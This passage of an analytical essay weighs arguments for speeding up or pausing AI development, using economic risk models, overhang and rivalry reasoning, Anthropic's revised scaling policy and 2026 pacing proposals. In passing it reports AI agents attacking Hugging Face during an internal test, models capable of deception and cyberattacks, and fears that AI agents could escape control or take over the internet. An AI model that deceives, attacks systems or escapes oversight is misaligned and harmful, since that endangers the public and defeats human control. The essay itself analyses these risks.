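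The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number usually written γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling. In this model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a case with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, risk peaks after about 25 years, and humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the inputs are standard estimates, but they chose others to make the illustration clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

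That gain is small because most of the danger in the simulation comes later. After the peak, risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent of its value each year, so people face it for centuries. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would matter much more, at least halving the cumulative risk and raising the chance of survival to 81 per cent or more. Somebody who cared only about survival could accept a one-off risk of 19 per cent from AI to get that doubling, if the alternative were never getting it.

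But the alternative could also be to get the technology a year later. A year at today's risk reduces humanity's chances by about a thousandth, so waiting would be worth it if a year of safety work cut AI's one-off risk even from 19 per cent to 18.9. In this simulation, background danger is therefore a strong reason to want the technology eventually, but it gives very little reason to hurry.

### What the growth model leaves out

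The model covers an acceleration of every technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which danger grows with technology, but protective policies improve only with time. In one version, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of survival if technology grows slowly, and none if it grows faster with the same protective policies. Speeding up AI alone would not accelerate every technology together, so the paper doesn't show that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, praises the paper and ends by suggesting this.

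They also assume that governments buy the right amount of safety. If governments do much worse, acceleration may help less or even do harm. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, though the two writers think this figure is probably far too low.

New technology can also be dangerous because people are trying it for the first time. In a discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the original 2020 version expected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the risk would drop almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That seems too optimistic while thousands of nuclear warheads exist, but it is a good objection to treating all risk as state risk.

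The 2024 version considers whether faster experimentation raises total risk. If running two experiments at once is exactly twice as dangerous as running one, speeding up leaves the total risk unchanged, because people face double the yearly risk for half as long. If doubling the pace makes each year three times as dangerous, the total risk rises by half. If it makes each year only one and a half times as dangerous, the total falls by a quarter. Careful policy strengthens the case for speed when one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new germs does. Protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself doesn't have this advantage.

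The December 2025 version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, finds that the growth rate with the least cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". It explains, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if crowding experiments together makes them more dangerous. For example, suppose existing dangers pose an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and new experiments add another 0.1 per cent at today's pace and four times as much at double the pace. Today's pace is then the safest. If the experiments were four times as dangerous, half today's pace would be safest, and if the existing dangers were four times as great, double today's pace would be. A safest rate above zero therefore means that stopping for ever isn't the safest choice, but it doesn't show whether people are now going too slowly or too fast.

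Aschenbrenner had already warned in the abstract of the earlier version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research shrink quickly. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review by two people with input from Trammell, had advised readers not to change their views much because of that version.

### How much risk is growth worth?

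Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how speed affects the chance of survival, while the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that, while in use, raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. People choose how long to run it, then switch it off and stay at the level of consumption they have reached. Jones describes the 1 per cent as "completely made up".

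They should keep running it until

*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk*

The right side is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ. Since extinction and growth both affect everybody, present and future, the number of people cancels out, as it did for Bostrom in 2003.

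| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, and people should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ.

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even a singularity with infinite consumption would raise it only a little. Using Jones's numbers for an average American, the ceiling is about a sixth above present well-being when γ is 2 and a twelfth above it when γ is 3. Getting infinite wealth tomorrow would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 per cent when γ is 2, or 8 per cent when γ is 3.

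Poorer people have more to gain. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times a year's consumption. That person would want to run the AI for about five years at the 2 per cent risk that makes the average American refuse it. Both face the same risk of extinction, so one must accept the other's choice, as with Bostrom's old and young patients.

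Jones leaves out ordinary growth. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary for non-economists, explains that the people in his model get no growth after they switch the AI off. Stopping therefore looks worse than it would in a world that still got slowly richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lets extinction risk build up to a limit as consumption grows, and reaches a similar result about well-being. When γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

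The acceptable risk rises if AI also extends lives. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) reports that even with γ at 3, people should accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent if AI would halve death rates. For example, if people die at a rate of 1 per cent a year and value each year of life 1 per cent less than the year before, halving their death rate makes their remaining lives worth a third more. That gain offsets a one-in-four chance of losing everything.

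Jones explains that a person dies whether the cause is cancer or AI, so only the total risk matters. That is true for the person but not on the impersonal view, because people who die of cancer can leave children behind, while an extinction leaves nobody. Jones argues that the exception holds even for a planner who discounts the future very little. The exception would still be hard to defend to somebody who shared the view Bostrom held in 2003 and expected the future to be long.

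Jones has also estimated how much people should pay to reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. According to the investment blog Klement on Investing, his figure is 29.5 per cent of GDP a year when future generations do count.

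Such spending could make the wait shorter as well as safer. In Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would fall from 38 years to about 21 if safety work cut that risk by a fifth each year instead of a tenth.

### Where the models disagree

The table gives the smallest cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe that would make a year's delay worthwhile under each model. The values differ widely.

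| Assumptions | Cut that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today count, and AI would prevent every death | 0.76 percentage points |
| Only long-run survival counts, with a background risk of 0.1% a year (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation) | 0.07 points |
| Everybody counts, the future lasts a billion years, and there is no background risk (Bostrom in 2003) | 0.0000001 points |

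Most of the disagreement depends on four quantities. The first two are the yearly risk from everything other than AI and the share of that risk that advanced AI would remove. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, the middle figure would be roughly ten times as high and close to the figure for people alive today. The third is how long humanity would last after a successful transition, which determines how far a cut in risk outweighs a delay. The fourth is γ, which matters most if AI mainly makes people richer and much less if it lets them live longer.

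The last is how much a year of waiting would reduce the danger from AI, and the models simply assume an answer. Bostrom and Binder assume the risk falls steadily with time, Jones sets a fixed risk for each year of use, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the risk depend on the overall level of technology and how fast it advances.

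## Would slowing down now make the later transition more dangerous?

Bostrom and Binder both assume in their models that waiting makes AI safer, or at worst leaves the danger unchanged. Some people who favour speed think waiting could make AI more dangerous. If they are right, even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to hurry.

### A jump after the pause

A pause on training new systems does not stop chips and training methods from improving. When the pause ends, developers can use several years of improvements at once, so the first new system may be far more capable than anything people have learned to handle. People who make this argument call the unused capacity an overhang.

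OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" made this argument in February 2023. It said the safest course was for artificial general intelligence to arrive early and then improve slowly, partly because less unused computing power would have built up by then. That September Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, made a similar point in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". OpenAI's later conduct fitted the argument badly, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would enlarge any overhang.

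Suppose chips and methods each double in power every year, so the largest system anyone can train grows fourfold a year. If its present size is 1, then without a pause developers train systems of size 4, 16 and 64 over the next three years and reach 1,024 in year 5. The table shows the effect of a three-year pause on training, after which fourfold growth resumes.

| What continues during the pause | First system afterwards | When developers reach 1,024 |
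|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 64 | Year 5 |
| Only chips improve, as usual | 8 | Year 6.5 |
| Only chips improve, at half speed | 2.8 | Year 7.25 |
| Neither improves | 1 | Year 8 |

In the first row, developers reach size 1,024 at the same time as they would have without a pause. In this example, an overhang can cancel the delay but cannot make developers reach that size sooner. People lose the chance to learn from systems of size 4 and 16, but researchers get three extra years to study the systems they already have. Whether the first row is worse than no pause therefore depends on whether they learn more from three years with an old system or from one year with each of two new ones.

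The usual reply to the overhang argument is that the first row is unrealistic, because a pause would also slow investment in chips. Companies buy chips for AI because they expect to train and sell better systems, and if a law forbade the better systems, they would buy fewer. In Kurzweil's own model, too, computers improve more slowly when people spend less on them. The reply is probably right that investment would slow, but it wouldn't stop, because a pause on training would still let companies sell access to existing systems, which also takes many chips. The likely result is therefore somewhere in the middle of the table.

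A government could also limit how sharply training runs grow after the pause. If it allowed them to grow fourfold every six months, developers would need eighteen months to reach 64 times the starting size, and would pass through 4 and 16 times first. A limit of this kind works well for chips, because inspectors can count them, but less well for methods, which can't be counted.

The overhang argument is weak against short pauses. At fourfold growth a year, a six-week pause would make the next system only about 17 per cent larger than it would have been. The argument is much stronger against a ban that lasts for decades. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which the ban holds until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. If chips doubled in power every year, a task that needs a thousand chips now would need about one in ten years, so enforcing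 the ban by monitoring large data centres would become less and less effective.

This argument assumes only that people who have paused will start again, or that somebody will break the ban. It doesn't require advanced AI to be inevitable. If everyone gave the technology up for good, the spare capacity would do no harm.

### When only the careful stop

Rivalry gives people another safety reason to hurry. If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, a careless developer may build the first very powerful system. The issue here is whether restraint is wise for those who practise it; the earlier section on rivalry covers whether it can hold.

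Suppose that the first such system decides what happens next. A careful company could build it now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or after a year's extra work with a 5 per cent risk. Its careless rival would run a 30 per cent risk. If *q* is the chance that the rival overtakes during that year, the careful company makes the world safer by waiting if

*5 × (1 − q) + 30 × q < 10*

which holds when *q* is below one in five. With a large lead it should wait, and with a small one it should not.

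This conclusion assumes that only the first system matters. If each company's system is a separate danger, and neither protects people from the other, the total risk is 37 per cent when the careful company hurries and 33.5 per cent when it waits, so waiting is safer even if the rival finishes first. The argument from rivalry therefore works only if the leader reduces the danger from the follower's system, for example by defending people against it or by setting rules that the follower has to obey.

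The leader's haste may also make the follower more careless. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it induces others to race too. If the careful company's slowing down led the rival in the example to cut its risk from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, waiting would be better for any *q* up to one half.

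### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic is the most important real case. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026.

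Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

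The policy states that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic had met its one demanding standard, protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost and without a long pause. It changed the pledge because of what it expected the next standards to require.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for that expectation:

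- The evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but neither could it show that the risk was high. A pause on such evidence would be unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to join.
- American politics had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

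Only the last of these is close to the argument from rivalry, but it differs because a company that cannot meet a standard could still stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, addressed that option in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He saw no plausible way to reach that kind of security in about two years without pausing, potentially for years, and he did not think Anthropic should pause on its own. He feared that others would see a pause based on unclear evidence as a false alarm, though he allowed that pausing might someday be the best way to warn people.

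Karnofsky disagrees with his company's description of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he finds it implausible that all the other developers would slow down too. If some of them would continue even when assured that everyone else had stopped, an agreement would not help, and the argument from rivalry would come much closer to a claim of inevitability. On Anthropic's official account, the argument shows only that pausing alone is worse than pausing together. In his 2023 post *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause. He also disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

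The company kept some promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own safeguards are worse. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. These conditions seem hard to meet. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be rare.

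Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was always conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

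They also say the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to decide that it had not reached a threshold, because reaching one could force an expensive pause. They preferred honesty about this to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that a Risk Report, the regular public assessment that the new policy requires, would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken theirs.

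Some critics were harsher. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that a cautious developer stops being cautious if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one. The second objection is serious, because the argument from rivalry favours the careful developer only while its system is safer. In the numerical example, if hurrying raised the careful company's risk from 10 per cent to 30, it would matter very little which company came first.

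### How much time a lead buys

How long a careful developer can wait depends on the size of its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months in November 2026, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. People have long disputed such figures, partly because the size of the gap depends on what they compare. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. That is a short gap, but a model that matches another on published tests may be less capable in use, and a company may have a better model it has not released.

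Even Amodei's range allows very different policies. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead over China and an eighth of a twelve-month one. A nine-month pause by every American company would put China ahead in the first case but leave a three-month American lead in the second. Both leads are longer than the gap between the American companies. An American law that slowed all of them equally would therefore remove the first obstacle to restraint, and would not by itself lose the lead over China unless it lasted too long.

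Amodei had been less willing to slow down in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay from that month, describes how a "country of geniuses in a data center" could go wrong, including through AI that escapes control, misuse, concentration of power and mass unemployment. He nevertheless called it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially, because other companies would continue, as would authoritarian countries even if every democracy stopped. He did see room for a modest slowdown if democracies denied those countries advanced chips and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

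Häggström read this essay, like Bostrom's paper, as an argument for accelerationism. He praised Amodei for writing so openly about the risks, but objected that he caricatured people who expect disaster and dismissed their theory by appealing to his own experience of building AI. He was most appalled by the ending, which closes with "We have no time to lose." By the definition used here, the essay is only partly accelerationist. Amodei wanted to stay ahead of rivals, which in practice means moving about as fast as they do, but he also wanted room to be careful. Häggström's objection to the appeal to experience is fair, since Amodei gave readers no way to check it.

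By the end of November, Amodei's company, Anthropic, had voluntarily slowed down. It delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the slowdown, whereas OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year followed failures of its own systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that it is not a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster.

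Amodei called the delays costly. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, listed only eleven days earlier, jumped on the news. This is weak evidence that slowing down does a company little harm, since share prices move for many reasons and six weeks is not long. It does count against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down. The larger harm, a rival taking the lead, would take longer to appear.

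### Learning from the real system

People who favour speed also argue that safety researchers need the most capable systems to make progress. Belrose stressed this in 2023, and Bostrom bases his advice to hurry first and pause later on the same argument. He expects researchers who have the real system to study how it fails while slowly raising its abilities, and to build oversight into it.

This argument is plausible, but it is about when to pause, and it supports pausing at the end. It also applies mainly to pauses in training. If a company trains a system and delays only its release, the company's own researchers can still study it, though outsiders usually can't.

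Safety research also needs time. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help people with dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous. One reason it gave was that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Faster development would make this problem worse. Researchers can learn more from a newer system, but only if they have enough time to study it before the next one replaces it.

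A short pause is more likely to help when researchers still have many unanswered questions about existing systems, and a long one is more likely to be wasted once they have answered the ones they can by studying those systems. Nobody has measured how many of these questions remain. The argument also assumes that somebody will eventually build a more powerful system, because otherwise nobody would need to learn how to make it safe. But someone who thinks this is likely has nearly as much reason to prepare as someone who thinks it is certain.

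### Fourteen ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of AI. He does not estimate how likely any of them is. The last column of the table adds a judgement on whether an agreement among all the leading countries would help.

| What could go wrong | Would a wide agreement help? |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later | No |
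| Badly designed rules add costs and paperwork without reducing the real risks | No |
| Development continues underground or in less scrupulous hands | Yes |
| An exemption for national security pushes work into the military | Yes, if it covers military work |
| Governments ignore the calls, no disaster follows, and people stop listening to warnings | No |
| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and sharpens rivalry | Partly |
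| Countries that sign an agreement cheat, or accuse one another of cheating | It creates this danger |
| A recession and general pessimism increase conflict | No |
| People stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce | No |
| Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, and society becomes more totalitarian | It may make this worse |
| An overhang builds up and causes a jump | Partly, if it covers chips and methods |
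| The campaign breeds extremism and polarises opinion | No |
| AI companies and officials close ranks and push safety researchers aside | No |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | It may make this worse |

Only a few of these dangers come mainly from a lack of coordination. Making a pause international would address military exemptions and developers moving abroad, but it would raise problems of enforcement and permanence. Several of the dangers come from campaigning badly rather than from pausing, and they would exist for any controversial policy.

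Some of the dangers also exclude one another. A permanent ban that holds everywhere would prevent a jump, and a pause that collapses within months would not become permanent. No single pause could suffer from all fourteen dangers, so adding them up would be a mistake. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign could still do good, for example by bringing more money into safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

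Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A company that is ahead can use its lead to take precautions without a regulator, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A moratorium by one government can last longer, but it brings more danger of bureaucracy, militarisation and misuse of power. An international prohibition can stop work from moving abroad, but if it went on too long, nobody outside it would be left to force a decision. Bostrom compares this last danger to a swimmer who balks at cold water and keeps deciding to go in later, since each generation of officials could find its own reason to wait.

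This last worry, that a pause could become a permanent ban, conflicts with the claim that rivalry makes AI unstoppable. An agreement could become permanent only if rivals kept to it, in which case AI would not be inevitable. Someone who opposes a pause can be unsure whether rivals would break an agreement or make it permanent, but cannot treat both outcomes as certain.

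## Does inevitability support speed, or only steering?

People who expect rivals to defeat any pause can still try to influence what technology arrives, even if they can't delay it. Vinge suggested as much when he remarked that people could set the initial conditions of a singularity he thought nobody could prevent. The argument for steering extends his remark. If advanced AI is certain to come, but its form, the order in which its parts arrive and the safeguards around it are still undecided, people should put their effort into those.

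This doesn't yet rule out speed, because the date may also be open. But certainty that superintelligence will arrive raises the value of safety work, since safeguards for a machine that nobody builds are wasted. An engineer who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of ever existing should value that work half as much as he would if he were sure. Speeding up development, however, is worth less if the technology would come anyway.

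### A year or a percentage point

Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of starting a good period that lasts until some fixed date, and a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The table compares two achievements by the expected number of good years gained from each.

| Length of the good period | AI arrives a year earlier | Chance of success rises from 80% to 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
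| 100 years | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 years | 0.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 years | 0.8 | 100 |

Arriving a year earlier adds one year, which people enjoy in four cases out of five, so it is worth 0.8 years on average. Raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point adds an average of a hundredth of the whole period, which is worth more if the period lasts longer than 80 years. The comparison is closer for somebody who counts only people alive today, because preventing a year's deaths is worth about three-quarters of a percentage point.

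Nobody knows how much effort either achievement takes, but the table does show how unreliable steering can be and still be worth trying. If the good period lasts 1,000 years, an attempt to gain the extra point needs only an 8 per cent chance of working to match a guaranteed gain of one year. If the period lasts 100 years, the attempt needs an 80 per cent chance. An accelerationist who expects a long and good future therefore has to argue that steering almost never works.

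### Protection first

The best-known method of steering is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in his 2002 paper on existential risks, where he took a view close to inevitability. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies developed and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, he wanted people to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

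In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and three co-authors turned the idea into a principle for governments. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes a dangerous technology less harmful, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology protects people from the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job as the dangerous technology with less risk, and their example was low-emission energy.

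In November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a name that accelerationists might like: "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. One of his examples was cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, which protects people from airborne germs whether natural or engineered. This is a good example because clean air is hard to use as a weapon, and nobody needs to identify the attacker or ban anything. By 2025 Buterin doubted that defence would always be enough, and suggested that governments might also need the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

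Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but people who saw the damage they caused paid for alternatives years before these could compete. He says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity, but that is about their share of generating capacity. They supplied roughly a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Either figure would still have seemed absurd to most energy companies in 1990.

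The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. A product that starts at four times its rival's price and follows this pattern catches up after a little over six doublings, when total production is about 75 times its starting level. A government has to subsidise the product only until then. After that, competition favours solar panels instead of coal.

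Some substitutes for a technology exist because people decided to develop them, which weakens one of Mechanize's arguments. Barnett and his colleagues said nuclear power was easy to restrict because it had good substitutes, which suggests that people can restrict a technology only when a good substitute happens to exist.

Even in theory, it can be difficult to decide which technology to develop first. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers whether people should try to simulate human brains in computers before building other kinds of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on that chapter, summarises the reasons for and against. Simulated people might inherit human values and help to control the later machines, but humanity would then pass through two dangerous transitions instead of one. If the first carried a 10 per cent risk and cut the risk of the second from 20 per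 cent to 10, the total risk would be 19 per cent, hardly better than the original 20. Research on simulating brains might also produce brain-like AI by accident, which Bostrom thought would probably be bad.

### If competition defeats bans, does it defeat steering too?

Accelerationists have a good reply. Barnett and colleagues say that people may try to steer technology by banning some things and "aggressively pursuing others", but that both only delay the inevitable. If they are right, people can no more choose the form technology takes than they can choose whether it arrives.

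Steering often requires somebody to give something up. A rule that companies may build only safe machines is also a ban on unsafe ones, so a government has to detect and punish violations, as with any other ban. If the safe machine is less capable, as Vinge expected, whoever cheats gets ahead. Anyone who thinks rivalry makes a ban hopeless therefore can't simply assume that safeguards will survive rivalry.

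The reply depends on how much of the machine's power the safeguards take away. In the earlier example of two countries, a country gains 10 by building a machine alone and loses 100 in a disaster, so under a ban it is tempted to cheat if it thinks the chance of disaster is below one in eleven. If the two countries instead agree on a safe design that gives up a fifth of the machine's power, secretly dropping the safeguards gains a country only 2, and it is tempted only if it thinks the chance is below about one in fifty. Governments that disagree about the risk could therefore keep such an agreement when they couldn't keep a ban. If the safe design gave up nearly all the machine's power, the temptation would be almost as strong as under a ban.

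So some steering can survive competition, including safeguards that place little burden on developers or become easy with practice. Competition probably defeats more burdensome safeguards unless somebody enforces them.

### Have people changed the form or order of a technology?

Some of the failures Mechanize lists are less relevant than they look. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In both cases, rulers tried to keep a technology or its products away from people, and nobody offered a better version.

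The Clipper Chip is a fairer test. In the 1990s the American government promoted this device, which would have encrypted messages while letting officials read them when authorized. The government was trying to change the form of encryption, and the attempt soon collapsed. For most users the chip was worse than software they could get over the internet.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Mechanize, because they gave as decisive an advantage as any technology has. People couldn't prevent them, but they did change the safeguards on them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code. A locked bomb is just as destructive when authorized people use it, so the United States gave up very little.

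In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments went further and agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. People kept using refrigerators, but manufacturers replaced the CFCs in them with other chemicals. The phase-out was helped a great deal by chemical companies' ability to make substitutes at a bearable price.

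There is less evidence that societies can change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago cites the American space programme, which the government pursued for reasons that had little to do with profit. He thinks it produced technologies that might otherwise have taken decades, and it gave makers of integrated circuits an early market. This counts against a fixed order, but it is an example of speeding up a technology, which one rich country can do by itself. Holding back a dangerous technology until protection is ready is harder. With energy, protection came long after the danger. Drago admits that climate damage built up slowly enough for people to respond, and that AI may not give them that time.

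The closest example of protection developed in advance may be the American military's decision in 2013 to fund Moderna, then a small company, to develop messenger-RNA medicines against infectious diseases. When Covid arrived seven years later, the company designed a vaccine within days. But this didn't require anyone to delay a virus, and the funders didn't know which disease was coming.

Drago points out that the founders of Mechanize are also trying to change the order, by building machines that replace workers before anyone has built competitive tools to assist them. If the order were fixed, their company couldn't affect it. They could answer that they change only the date, but that assumes the rival tools would lose whenever they arrived. Drago thinks the timing matters because workers are also customers, and the market for tools that help them will shrink as they lose their jobs.

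### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 some of the people building AI proposed pacing, a position between speed and a halt. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, and Amodei (2026) linked to it in September when he took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

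Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The attack was real, but the forecast comes from the head of a company, and he offered no calculation for it.

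Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared doing safety research then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models had since become capable of deception and cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. He believed a well-used extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom had argued for pausing late on similar grounds.

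His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors of this kind.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
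3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. Musk's version would give the public a safer product, but the dangers inside the laboratory would grow as fast as before. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so withholding a release would not have prevented it.

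As a condition, Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This may make the second step safer but the third harder, since China would be asked to join an agreement with countries that were trying to hold it back.

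### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an independent outsider would check them again, and a board committee would receive both sets of reports.

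The accord steers companies without slowing them, since none of these four layers limits how fast a company may go. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments.

### What had happened by December

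The first step went furthest. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team had company hardware and office space, and could publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. The right to publish matters because researchers had worried that laboratories could control outside reviews by restricting what reviewers saw or said.

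Mowshowitz called the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but thought neither company had fully kept them. He attributed this partly to the need to protect intellectual property, which makes real openness expensive and annoying. So even the least demanding of the three steps has drawbacks for companies, and competition has apparently already reduced what they are willing to do.

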